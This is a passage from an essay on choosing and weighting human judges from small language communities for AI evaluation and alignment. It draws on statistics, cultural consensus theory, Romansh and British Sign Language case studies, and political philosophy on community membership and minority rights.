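Suppose speakers pass 60% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers, and all the answers are equally hard to judge. Three judges who rate 100 answers each give a standard error of 9.1 points. If they rate 1,000 each, the error only falls to 8.7 points. Thirty judges who rate ten answers each also produce 300 verdicts, the same number as the first panel, but their standard error is 3.8 points.

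*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in real ratings. Using 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, the study simulated a model that answered as people do and a copy with 30% of its answers scrambled, then ran a statistical test for the difference in their accuracy. With new raters for every conversation, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019 (a lower value is stronger evidence). With the same raters throughout, as in a real project, the p-value was 0.045. In a collection of social media comments, where the same people had rated whole batches of 20, accounting for the repeated raters raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

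Some researchers recommend far more judges per item than a small dialect can supply. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed number of ratings, results can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses to each. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 judges per item are enough to estimate how polarised groups are, with little gain beyond that. Pandita and colleagues found that a single rating per comment was the most efficient design for some measures, but their comments came from a collection with 17,280 raters, and a project with three judges can't keep assigning items to new people.

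### When the community is tiny

A very small community has one statistical advantage. The usual standard error assumes that the people asked are a negligible part of the population. If a project asks n people out of only N, it can multiply the standard error by the finite population correction:

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

For 20 speakers out of 50, the finite population correction is √(30/49), or 0.78, so the standard error falls by about a fifth. If 60% of the speakers prefer A, it falls from 11.0 percentage points to 8.6. Asking all 50 would bring it to zero, because there would be no preferences left to estimate.

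But the correction makes little difference for panels as small as those projects use. With three judges from a community of 50, it lowers the standard error by 2%. With three judges for Cornish English, which Li and de Wynter estimate has at least 100,000 speakers, it has no measurable effect.

### Volunteers and paid recruits

This arithmetic assumes that the project picks its judges at random, which hardly any project can do. A random draw needs a list of the community's members, and they all have to be willing to take part. Nobody keeps a list of people who speak a dialect, and a diaspora is even harder to list. Projects instead rely on people who volunteer or sign up with an annotation company, and these people may differ from the rest of the community in ways that affect their answers.

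Suppose again that 60% of a community prefers A, but people who prefer B are twice as likely to take annotation work, perhaps because they are younger and spend more time online. Only 43% of the recruits will then prefer A. A panel of three will choose A 39% of the time, and a panel of 25 will choose it less than a quarter of the time. If the people running the project hire more annotators in the same way, they will become more confident in the wrong answer.

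A project can at least choose judges from more than one background. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of chatbot conversations in nine national varieties of English. For several of these varieties, the researchers hired judges through an annotation firm. They chose one Yoruba, one Igbo and one Hausa judge for Nigerian English, and people from Cebuano, Ilocano and Tagalog backgrounds for Philippine English. This makes the panels more varied, but they still aren't random samples. Each chosen group gets one vote whatever its size, and Nigerians from other groups get none.

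### Judges as informants

An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious wants to learn what they know, but she has no answer key and can't tell who knows most. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both the answers and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement alone. The intuition is that tennis players agree with one another about tennis more than non-players do, because they all know the same rules.

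Cultural consensus theory, as the method is known, makes three assumptions:

- Every question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the culture.
- Informants answer independently, so they agree only through shared knowledge or luck.
- Each informant has a fixed "competence", D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any question on the list.

Informants who don't know an answer guess among the L options. Two informants, i and j, can then match because both know the answer, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because neither knows and they make the same guess. Adding up these probabilities gives

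DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L

This makes it possible to calculate how much people know from how often they agree. Suppose three judges answer a long list of yes/no questions. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 77% of them, judges 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and judges 2 and 3 on 65%. With L = 2, the products of each pair's competences must be 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30, and the only competences that fit are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

The method then gives more weight to the judges who know more. If judge 1 answers yes to a question and the other two answer no, a majority vote gives no. But judge 1 is right 95% of the time, counting lucky guesses, while the others are right 80% and 75% of the time. If yes and no were equally likely before the judges answered, the probability that yes is correct is now 61%.

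Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who took a true/false quiz of 40 general knowledge questions. The competences they estimated without the answer key correlated 0.93 with the students' real scores. Four students, two of them weak, were enough to recover 37 of the 40 answers. The full group of 41 got one wrong, because most thought an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. Agreement alone doesn't distinguish a shared mistake from shared knowledge. This is less worrying for a dialect, because if nearly all its speakers use a word in a certain way, it's hard to see how they could be wrong about its meaning.

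Romney and colleagues also calculated how many informants a study needs. These are the numbers required to settle yes/no questions with at least 99% confidence:

| Average competence | To settle 95% of questions | To settle 99% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | well over 30 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 13 |

Nine judges is a realistic number for many small communities, but three is too few. Three judges with a competence of 0.7 reach 99% confidence only when they all agree, and they all give the right answer to about 61% of the questions. When they split two to one, the majority has an 85% chance of being right.

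### When there are two norms

These small numbers depend on the assumption that each question has a single answer. An informant with a competence of 0.2 is right 60% of the time, so people who know very little can produce the same votes as a community that is split 60 to 40 over a matter of taste. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that consensus models can't be applied to a single question. With a longer list of questions, a low correlation between informants' answers is a warning sign. Romney and colleagues doubt their model applies when the average correlation is much below 0.3, and it would be about 0.04 for people who split 60 to 40 on every question.

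Their main test uses factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that would explain who agrees with whom. If everyone draws on the same body of knowledge, the first factor should explain several times as much of the agreement as the second, and every informant should have a positive score on the first.

In a Guatemalan town, the test passed for one set of questions and failed for another. When 24 people were asked which of 27 diseases were contagious, they agreed closely, and the largest factor accounted for 69% of the variation while the next accounted for 8%. But when 23 people said whether each disease needed a hot or a cold medicine, the top two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores on the larger one. Romney and colleagues checked whether the other 12 people formed a culture of their own and found that they didn't. The town had no shared set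 of beliefs about hot and cold medicines for the method to recover.

Three judges are too few to run this test properly. Their three pairwise comparisons are only enough to estimate their three unknown competences, which leaves no information to check whether the model fits. Suppose 70% of a dialect's speakers follow one spelling norm and 30% follow another. About a third of random panels will contain only people from the larger camp and show no sign of a second norm. Another 44% will have two judges from the larger camp and one from the smaller, and the method will rate the one from the smaller camp as a poor informant. The judge from Penzance who failed an answer for sounding like Bristol could lose influence this way despite knowing the local dialect perfectly well.

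*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes a version of cultural consensus theory that allows several "consensus truths" in one population. But a project can detect two camps only if it has enough judges from each. Otherwise the smaller camp's norm will probably disappear from the tests as well. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human ones, a model that followed the smaller of two groups rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. The paper recommends different versions of the test for researchers who want a model to represent each perspective.

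The independence assumption can fail too. If judges agree only because they follow the same detailed guidelines, the theory's estimates of their competence in the culture will still be high.

The theory is a poor fit for values, because Romney and colleagues designed it for shared knowledge and thought preferences would need other models. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) nevertheless applied it to World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries and from ten language models. In some domains, models had higher competence scores than people. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high score means closeness to the majority's pattern of answers, not better cultural knowledge. Someone who dissents from her country's usual view of religion can know her culture well and still get a low score.

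### What the judges are asked

A project can ask judges to report on their community instead of giving their own views. Oh and colleagues told their judges to report how people in their country generally use English, not how they use it themselves, so that judges wouldn't treat their own habits as the norm.

The wording of the question can reverse the result without anyone giving a false answer. Suppose 30% of a community uses a certain expression. If a project asks three random members whether they use it, at least two will say no 78% of the time. If it asks the same three whether people in the community use it, all of them may truthfully say yes. Answers to the second question draw on everyone the judges have listened to, so three judges can report on many more people than themselves. They can also make the same mistake, for instance if they all grew up in the same city or think of the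 expression as a stereotype.

For Irish, Scottish, Indian, Philippine and Nigerian English, all three judges agreed in 82.1% of cases on whether a feature was present, with rates from 76.0% to 89.4% across the five varieties. This means that a pair of judges agreed about 88% of the time on average. These figures don't correct for chance agreement, so they aren't comparable with the AC1 scores for Cornish or Yorkshire English.

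Oh and colleagues also used a scale from 1 to 4 instead of asking for a yes or no. A 3 meant a feature was common but not obligatory. The British judge gave this rating to "ring" as a replacement for "call", since both are natural in Britain. Unlike a majority label, a scale like this can record that two norms coexist.

They then asked whether a chatbot should use each grammatical feature itself. Every judge said that people commonly use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model shouldn't. In some varieties, the judges rejected up to 90% of the features listed in a standard linguistic atlas. Other native speakers later compared replies that used only the approved features with replies that used all the features people use. They preferred the restricted version in 81% of pairs and the fuller one in 4%, though the preference was much stronger in Ireland (99%) than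 in India (53%).

A panel can answer a question well even if the question doesn't suit the purpose. Painter and colleagues asked judges what sounded more dialectal, but a model trained to sound that way might learn exactly the features that speakers don't want from a chatbot. It would help to ask judges separately what they say themselves, what they hear around them and what they want a model to say.

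### Borrowing from a larger population

Even with the right question, three votes are weak evidence, and a statistician may want to combine them with what is known about a larger population. Partial pooling does this with a weighted average:

(n × group mean + k × majority mean) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of judges from the small group, and k is the number of judges that the majority's view counts for. Suppose all three judges from a small community approve of a reply, so the group mean is 1.0, while only 20% of the majority approves. With n = 3 and k = 10, the estimate is (3 + 2)/13, or 0.38. The project would estimate that most of the community does not approve, even though every member it asked did. At least seven unanimous judges would be needed to raise the estimate above one half, and thirty would raise it to 0.80.

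The usual way to choose k is to divide the variance of individual votes by the variance of the groups' true means. If the votes have a variance of about 0.2, k = 10 amounts to assuming that small communities typically differ from the majority by about 14 points. If they typically differ by 40 points, k should be 1.25, and the same three judges give an estimate of 0.76. The result depends heavily on how much the project expects small communities to differ from the majority, and three votes are too few to check that expectation.

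There is still a good case for pooling, because a few votes can easily mislead. If a community shares the majority's view and only 20% of its members approve, at least two of three random judges will still approve about one time in ten. Taken at face value, those votes would suggest a cultural difference that doesn't exist. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that models that produce such false differences amplify stereotypes. They accept partial pooling for groups with little data, as long as researchers state its assumptions.

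But pooling lowers error by pulling small groups toward the majority, so it helps communities that resemble the majority at the expense of those that don't. With three judges, a majority mean of 0.2 and k = 10, the typical (root mean square) errors are:

| True approval in the community | Three votes alone | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 17 points | 54 points |

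If most small communities are like the one in the top row, pooling will improve the average score across communities but give badly wrong results for the one in the bottom row. This error won't show in the average, which is a reason to follow Wu and Bodhwani's advice and publish the number of judges and the uncertainty for each group.

Pooling a community's judgements with those of outsiders is safest when there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ. Judges from elsewhere can help assess whether a text breaks off halfway or a piece of code runs, because these have little to do with dialect. Pooling is riskiest for the features that set the community apart. Combining Cornish judgements of natural phrasing with those of English speakers elsewhere would push the estimate toward phrasing that isn't Cornish. On values, a pooled figure may be a reasonable guess at what a community would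 say, and could help a project decide where to look for more judges. Recording it as the community's verdict would be misleading, because the figure may come mostly from other people's judgements.

The best population to borrow from can change with the question, and it doesn't have to be the national majority. People in Devon are probably a better source on the grammar of Cornish English than people in London. For a diaspora, speakers in the home country may help with the language, while neighbours in the new country know more about local schools and hospitals. But similarity can mislead, as the West Frisian judges' complaints about answers in Dutch show.

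A project can check its choice of population and k if many members of the community have already answered some of its questions. It can hide all but three answers to each question, estimate the community's view with each candidate population and value of k, and see which estimate comes closest to the full result. The comparison should include the three votes without pooling. If no question has had more than three judges, this check is impossible, and the project should publish the three votes next to any pooled estimate.

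## Who belongs to the community, and why should its verdict count?

Before drawing judges at random from a community, or looking for its best informants, someone has to decide who belongs to it. A few wrong decisions about borderline cases hardly matter in a large population, but in a small one, a rule that excludes people who have moved away can remove most of the available judges.

Who belongs also depends on why the community's verdict should count. If it counts because members know the language, a fluent emigrant qualifies. But she may not qualify if it counts because members live with the results, and a newcomer who speaks the language badly may then have a better claim.

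### Tests of membership

For example, four people might have ties to a mountain village with its own minority language. An emigrant grew up there and moved to a city at 25. Her son is a heritage speaker, meaning he grew up hearing the language at home but speaks another one better. A nurse moved to the village at 40, learned the language and uses it with patients every day. A man of 90 is one of the last people who use it for everything.

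| Test | Emigrant | Her son | Nurse | Elder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | In | Arguable | Out | In |
| Residence | Out | Out | In | In |
| Upbringing in the village | In | Out | Out | In |
| Descent | In | In | Out | In |
| Self-identification | Her choice | His choice | Her choice | His choice |
| Recognition by other members | Usually in | Doubtful | Doubtful | In |
| Shared norms | In, if hers are still current | Partly | In, if she has learned them | In, unless younger speakers have changed them |

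Only the elder passes nearly every test, so a project that insisted on all of them would soon have no judges.

AI researchers usually ask for native speakers, because people who learned a language as children tend to notice mistakes that others miss. But this excludes the nurse, who may now speak the language better than the emigrant's son. Residence is a better guide to who knows the village as it is today. Descent is not evidence of fluency, but descendants may have a claim over recordings of their grandparents, including a claim to keep those recordings out of a training set.

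Self-identification respects people's own sense of who they are, but because annotation work pays, some people will claim a dialect they barely speak. Asking other members to vouch for candidates would catch many of them, although it would also let a few well-connected people shut out anyone they disliked.

In *Sociolinguistic Patterns* (1972), William Labov defined a speech community by "participation in a set of shared norms", not by whether its members talk alike. The New Yorkers he studied differed widely in how often they pronounced the r in words like "fourth" and "floor", but they tended to agree that pronouncing it sounded more proper. By this test, the nurse belongs to the community once she judges a sentence the way her neighbours do.

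Shared norms describe a community well, but they are hard to use as a test of who belongs. A project would have to know the norms before it could choose the judges, and it needs the judges to learn the norms. If it keeps only the people who agree with one another, it will find a consensus whether or not the community has one. Later sociolinguists objected that people share norms only in part, and that most of us belong to several speech communities at once.

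### Romansh and its competing norms

Romansh is a Romance language from the Swiss canton of Graubünden. It has around 40,000 speakers, according to Swissinfo's *Romansh-speaking Switzerland loses two municipalities*, and only about 40% of them live in Romansh territory. A residence test would therefore exclude most speakers, about 24,000 people.

The official Romansh territory can also shrink when its speakers haven't moved. Swiss statisticians reclassified Surses, a municipality of about 2,500 people, as German-speaking. Yet Romansh is still a large part of everyday life there, according to *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter, and Vallader* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2025).

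Counting by language doesn't give a sharp boundary either. The Federal Statistical Office's *Languages* (2025) lists Romansh as a main language of 0.5% of the Swiss population. But 17% of the population have two or more main languages, so one person can count as both a Romansh speaker and a German speaker.

Even if everyone agreed on who speaks Romansh, those speakers would have no single norm to apply. The language has five regional varieties, which its speakers call idioms, and each has its own spelling and literature. Puter, one of the five, has been a written language since 1552. People from the Surselva valley in the west and the Engadine in the east often can't understand each other at first, and many switch to Swiss German. In the 1980s, the linguist Heinrich Schmid constructed a sixth variety, Rumantsch Grischun, as a common written standard.

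Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, asked Romansh speakers to rate human and AI translations of German texts into all six varieties of the language. The table shows the number of speakers, the number of people who rated fluency, and the correlation between their scores for the same passages (1 would be a perfect correlation).

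| Variety | Share of Romansh speakers | Speakers in 2000 (at least) | Fluency raters | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sursilvan | 50% | 18,000 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Vallader | 20% | 6,500 | 1 | Not measurable |
| Puter | 12% | 5,500 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Surmiran | 10% | 3,000 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Sutsilvan | 3% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Rumantsch Grischun | Nobody's native variety | – | 2 | 0.53 |

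Separate panels were essential here. A panel of three judges drawn at random from all Romansh speakers would have had a Sursilvan majority half the time and included a Sutsilvan speaker only about 9% of the time.

The raters also had to give a text meant to be in Vallader no more than 2 out of 6 if it contained many phrases from neighbouring Puter, and 0 if it was entirely in Puter, however well written it was. The three judges of Cornish English had no such rule, so each had to decide alone whether Bristol speech counted. The Romansh rule is easier to defend than a similar one for Cornish English would be, because dictionaries and schoolbooks already separate Vallader from Puter.

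Still, the boundary doesn't match how everyone speaks. People in the Val Müstair, at the eastern edge of Switzerland, write Vallader but speak a dialect called Jauer, in which "I" is *jau* instead of the Vallader *eu*. Vamvas and colleagues found that the idioms have well-settled standards for news, but that translators had more room to follow their own regional habits when translating social media posts and speech.

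The number of Vallader raters in the table is the result of disagreement among judges. Vamvas and colleagues found low agreement on Vallader fluency and on the accuracy of Sursilvan translations, so after consulting the raters they excluded three sets of ratings. They found replacements for Sursilvan, but for Vallader fluency they kept only the ratings of one person, who had scored 827 passages. That person may well be an excellent judge, but an excluded rater may have been following a different norm, and one judge's ratings alone can't show whether that happened.

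Raters agreed most on Sutsilvan, the smallest idiom. This further supports the view that agreement depends on the texts rather than on the number of speakers. Gemini 3 Pro's average score in Sutsilvan was almost two standard deviations below that of the human translations, so the difference was easy to judge. In Rumantsch Grischun the gap was only about half a standard deviation.

Rumantsch Grischun is the strangest case, because nobody grew up speaking it. Most Romansh speakers can read it at best, so fluency in a regional idiom doesn't make someone an authority on it. The people who know it well are those who write it for a living, such as translators of official documents. The canton and the federal government publish in it, so most Romansh text on the web is in a variety that hardly anyone uses at home.

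Researchers and AI models have tended to follow the available text. *Does mBERT understand Romansh? (2023)* uses the word "Romansh" for Rumantsch Grischun alone. When Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to translate into Sutsilvan, its output was slightly closer to the human translation in Rumantsch Grischun (BLEU 16.3) than to the one in Sutsilvan (14.8). Developers can counter this tendency. The training data for *Apertus* (2025), an open language model from Switzerland, include exercises in identifying the idiom of a sentence.

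### British Sign Language

Users of British Sign Language (BSL) live all over the United Kingdom, so residence doesn't help identify who belongs to the community. Descent doesn't help either, because most deaf children have hearing parents. *Chasing the Mythical Ten Percent* (Mitchell and Karchmer, 2004) puts the share in the United States at more than nine in ten. Many deaf people therefore learn to sign at school or as adults, while some hearing people learn sign language from deaf parents as their first language.

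Estimates of the community's size depend on which of these people count. In the 2021 census, about 22,000 people in England and Wales gave BSL as their main language. The British Deaf Association estimates that 151,000 people across the United Kingdom can use it, of whom 87,000 are deaf. Its total leaves out interpreters unless they also sign at home.

Suppose a project tests an animated figure that signs hospital instructions, using three judges drawn at random from those 151,000 people. Nearly two in five such panels would have a hearing majority. Some of the hearing judges would be native signers and better at spotting a wrong handshape than a deaf person who learned BSL at 16. But the hearing judges could read the instructions in English if the signing was bad, while the deaf person might depend on the signing.

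So it makes sense to ask different people about different things. Native signers, hearing or deaf, can say whether the signing is natural. Deaf patients, including late learners, can say whether they understand it and would accept it in place of a human interpreter.

BSL also has regional norms. In *Lexical Variation and Change in British Sign Language* (2014), Stamp, Schembri and colleagues found that the signs people used for colours, numbers and places varied with where they had gone to school, and that younger signers used fewer regional signs. A panel of young signers might mark an older person's ordinary sign for a number as a mistake.

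### Why a vote can't settle who votes

Before a community can vote on who belongs to it, somebody has to choose the voters. If another vote chooses them, somebody has to choose the voters for that one too. Frederick Whelan set out this boundary problem in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) and concluded that democratic procedures can't establish the group that is to use them.

Who gets to vote on a community's membership can decide the result. Suppose Romansh speakers vote on whether those who live outside Romansh territory should help judge chatbots. About 16,000 speakers live inside the territory and 24,000 outside. Imagine that 70% of those inside want residents only, while 80% of those outside want to include everyone. If only residents voted, they would exclude the speakers outside, but if all speakers voted, 60% would choose to include everyone.

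If only residents vote, 70% choose a residents-only panel. If everyone votes, 16,000 of the 40,000 (40%) choose it, and the proposal to include everyone wins. Each electorate chooses the panel that matches its own membership, and we can't tell from either result which electorate was the right one.

Projects take their definition of who belongs from outside the community, usually from a census, a law or a language organisation. This is reasonable as long as they don't present it as the community's own decision. They can also check whether the definition affects the verdict. A project that asks both residents and emigrants, and records where each judge lives, can count the votes with and without the emigrants. The verdict will often be the same. When it differs, publishing both results is more honest than choosing one and calling it the consensus.

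### Everyone whom a decision affects

One way to choose the voters without holding a vote is to apply the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This explains why a deaf patient should help judge a hospital's sign-language AI assistant, and why a linguist on another continent has a weaker claim to do so.

Robert Goodin defends the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), but he shows that it reaches much further than it seems. We can't list the people a decision affects until we know what the decision is, and that depends on who makes it. Suppose a foundation is considering paying for a translation tool for Sutsilvan. The choice affects Sutsilvan speakers. It also affects speakers of Ladin, a related language in northern Italy, if someone put Ladin on the agenda as an alternative, because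 they could then lose the money to Sutsilvan.

Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. This avoids the circularity, but it doesn't help in choosing three judges. Almost anything could be on the agenda, so nearly everyone in the world would have a say in nearly everything.

A more usable version gives people influence in proportion to their stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). But someone then has to measure the stakes, and people disagree about what counts. A German speaker in Graubünden might dislike hearing a public chatbot speak Romansh. That annoyance is real, but it seems wrong to give it the same kind of weight as a Romansh speaker's risk of misunderstanding a prescription.

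Being affected by a decision doesn't make someone good at judging it. A tourist who can't read Romansh may depend on a Romansh avalanche warning for her safety, but she has no idea whether its grammar is right. She has a claim to a warning in a language she knows. A project can use the all-affected principle to decide whose needs to consider, but it needs another way to choose whom to ask whether a sentence is correct.

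### Members know the practice

For language, the best reason to ask members is that they notice differences in fluency that someone who doesn't know the language would miss. When Romansh raters compared Gemini 3 Pro's translations with those of a much smaller model trained on authentic Romansh text, they found the smaller model more fluent in 63% of passages and Gemini more fluent in 15%.

But people who speak a language well can still be wrong about how others speak it. Wong (2026), in *Language, Place, and Social Media*, collected 54 words and grammatical features that Reddit users associated with New Zealand English. Wong then counted them in forums for six countries, and the users' beliefs mostly did not match the counts.

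Part of the mismatch may come from the forums, because some people who write in the New Zealand forums don't live there. People may also talk more about the words that amuse or embarrass them than about the ones they use most. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking judges to report on their whole community, as Oh and colleagues did. Speakers can judge whether a sentence sounds right more reliably than they can estimate how many other people would say it.

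This argument also gives no special standing to membership as such. If the nurse has learned the language as well as her neighbours, her judgement of a sentence is as good as theirs, whatever her ancestry, and the emigrant's son's ancestry doesn't help him if he hasn't learned it that well.

### Members live with the errors

Outsiders can be careless about mistakes they never encounter. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, describe a study in which native speakers reviewed ChatGPT's replies to eight less prestigious varieties of English. Those replies were 12% worse for condescension and 22% worse for demeaning content than replies to standard English. A developer who writes standard English may never receive such a reply, and so has less reason to notice the problem.

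It seems fair that the people who receive a chatbot's replies should be able to reject them. Unlike the argument from knowledge, this one includes members who speak the language imperfectly. A chatbot might talk down to the emigrant's son because his grammar is shaky.

But the people affected by the errors are often not the people who speak for the community. A team in a hurry will write to a language society or a well-known activist, who usually cares about the language more than most speakers do and may want different things from it. Smith and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African-American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to ones that used their own variety. An advocate who demanded a chatbot in the dialect out of respect for these speakers would have misreported what they wanted.

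An established organisation can misjudge its community too. In 1982, Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella body for Romansh language societies, published Schmid's guidelines for Rumantsch Grischun, a common written standard. When the authorities later tried to replace the idioms with this standard in schools, they met heavy resistance. Lia Rumantscha has since supported the idioms as well, by helping to build the translation tests for all six varieties. But a project that asked it for "the Romansh view" of a common standard in the 1980s could have received an answer that many Romansh parents rejected.

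It matters how someone came to speak for a community and whether its members can replace them. A project can ask a spokesperson to help find judges without letting that person give the verdict.

### A minority that always loses

If everyone in Switzerland voted on how a chatbot should write Romansh, the people whose main language is Romansh would need 199 votes each to match everyone else. Waiting for their share of the population to grow wouldn't help. It fell from 1.1% in 1910 to 0.5% in 2021, according to About Switzerland's *Allegra! A look at Romansh, Switzerland's fourth language* (2024).

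In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that majority rule has authority because it treats people as equals when they disagree, by giving each of them the same say. People who lose a vote are still treated as equals, since they may be in the majority next time. A persistent minority, however, loses on issue after issue because the same larger group always outnumbers it. Its members have equal votes, but their interests don't get equal consideration, and Christiano holds that this limits the authority of majority rule.

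The objection to protecting a small group is that it seems to break the rule of equal weight per person. If Sutsilvan, with 1,000 speakers, and Sursilvan, with 18,000, each get one verdict, then each Sutsilvan speaker has 18 times as much influence as each Sursilvan speaker.

This objection is right when the two groups are deciding the same thing. A chatbot may have to choose one idiom when a user asks for "Romansh" and gives no other clue, and it isn't obvious why 1,000 people should have as much say in that as 18,000. But each group can decide most questions about language for itself, so a persistent minority often doesn't need extra votes. Sutsilvan speakers can decide what good Sutsilvan is without overruling anyone in the Surselva valley, because the model can write one way for them and another way for everyone else.

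A small community may need more than its proportional share of the funding. Vamvas and colleagues collected 987 fluency ratings for Sutsilvan and 1,015 for Sursilvan, so Sutsilvan received roughly 17 times as many ratings per speaker. That can be fair, because a small population needs about as many judges as a large one.

Separate ballots raise the question of how far to subdivide a community. Romansh speakers are a permanent minority in Switzerland, as are Sutsilvan speakers among Romansh speakers and Jauer speakers among those who write Vallader. Smith and colleagues describe the same pattern in Mexico, where speakers of Nahuatl, an indigenous language, face prejudice as rural and backward, and urban Nahuatl speakers look down on rural ones in the same way. They warn that national AI projects, such as India's, may reduce the dominance of English but still favour some local varieties over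 others.

It makes sense to give two groups separate panels if people in one would mark the other's ordinary usage as wrong. By that standard, Puter and Vallader speakers need separate panels. Two villages that use different words for the same tool can share a panel, as long as it accepts both words.

### Protecting a culture and the people inside it

Will Kymlicka makes a broader case for minority rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that people need secure membership in a culture to be free, because their culture provides the options they choose from and makes those options meaningful. The majority has this security without effort because schools, courts and shops already use its language. A minority can lose it through other people's votes and purchases, so special rights can make the two groups more equal.

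Kymlicka distinguishes a group's claims to external protections, which limit what the larger society can do to the group, from its claims to internal restrictions, which limit what its own members can do. He supports many external protections and opposes most internal restrictions.

For AI, an external protection would stop a developer from replacing a community's verdict on its own language with a larger population's. An internal restriction would make a chatbot hold users to their community's norms even when they wanted something else. A Romansh teenager who mixes in German words may be glad that the model can write pure Vallader but not want it to correct her.

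Kymlicka's argument fits some communities better than others. Nearly all Romansh speakers also speak German and have a second culture to choose from, so if Romansh disappeared they would lose something they love, but not the ability to choose how to live. Kymlicka also gives immigrants weaker rights than national minorities because, he argues, immigrants usually chose to leave their old society, so his argument gives a diaspora less support. Deaf signers are neither immigrants nor a nation with a territory, so the argument would have to be extended to cover them.

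The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied to defenders of group rights in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999). She pointed out that much of what a culture hands down concerns marriage, children and the home, where many cultures give men power over women. Kymlicka's rule against internal restrictions doesn't cover all of this, because the pressure often comes from families in private rather than from formal rules. If a group's leaders are mostly older men, giving the group authority can increase their power.

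Suppose a young woman asks a chatbot, in her community's language, whether she may refuse a marriage her parents have arranged. The developer wants the model to respect her culture, and three judges recommended by a community organisation agree that she should obey. They may be describing the prevailing view accurately, but she has the most at stake, and the panel may include no one in her position. Okin's remedy was to ensure that women, especially young women, participate fully in any negotiation about group rights. In choosing judges, this would mean recruiting the people a norm constrains as well as those who uphold it.

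Several of Okin's critics replied in the same volume that she had made minority cultures look more uniform than they are and overlooked women who value and reinterpret their traditions. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to anyone who treats a community as having one view, including a project that stores the community's values as a single label.

Evidence from larger groups suggests that such a label will usually hide a lot. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics. The groups did differ on average; for example, men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did.

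But the members of each group also disagreed among themselves. Chance-corrected agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.35 among white participants, 0.44 among Black participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A village might be more united than these broad groups drawn from two countries, and the topics were contentious. Still, a project shouldn't assume that three people from a group can report "the group's values" unless it has checked that the group shares them.

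### Authority over language, cultural fit and values

On questions of language, the right test of membership is fluency in the variety. Someone who doesn't speak Cornish English has little standing to judge whether a sentence is good Cornish English, however strongly they feel about it, whether they are a tourist or a member of an AI company's safety team. The test admits the emigrant whose usage is still current and the nurse who has learned the variety well enough. The elder should have a vote too, and if younger speakers' usage has changed, the panel should accept both usages instead of letting either side correct the other.

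A professional translator may be the best judge of whether a text is good Rumantsch Grischun, but that gives her no special authority over which variety a school or public service should use. Whether children should learn to read in Rumantsch Grischun matters most to the children and their parents.

For cultural fit, recent experience of the place matters more than fluency. A German speaker who has lived in Surses for thirty years knows which school the children go to and when the last bus leaves. An emigrant who left in 1990 may speak fluent Romansh but not know either. If she now lives in Zurich, though, she may be the better judge of answers for Romansh speakers there, because she shares their daily life. A dispersed community doesn't have one local culture, so a project needs judges who know the place where the user lives.

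Some questions about values mainly concern the person who asks and others in the community, such as how to address an older relative or what to bring to a funeral. Members' views have the best claim to count on these questions, and a chatbot can tell the user what most members would expect. It should present this as information about the community, which leaves the user free to do otherwise. The young woman with the arranged marriage needs to know both what her relatives will think and that she can refuse.

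Outsiders also have a claim to a say on values that affect them. Suppose a landlord in a Romansh village asks a chatbot whether it would be right to let a flat only to Romansh speakers, so that the village doesn't become German-speaking as Surses did. The villagers have something real to lose, because Romansh municipalities have become German-speaking mainly through German speakers moving in. But a German-speaking family would be refused a home, and it would have no vote on a panel of Romansh speakers, however well chosen the panel was.

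## How does pooled training lose a minority?

Even after a project has decided whose judgement counts on each question and found people willing to give it, their view can be lost before it reaches the finished model. The project may collect too few of their comparisons, show them answers that are all alike, let others outvote them on each item, or average their judgements with everyone else's in a single reward model. The final test score may then hide the loss. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that standard training on human feedback largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. Training still resolves their disagreements, often in a way nobody chose.

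### Whose comparisons a project collects

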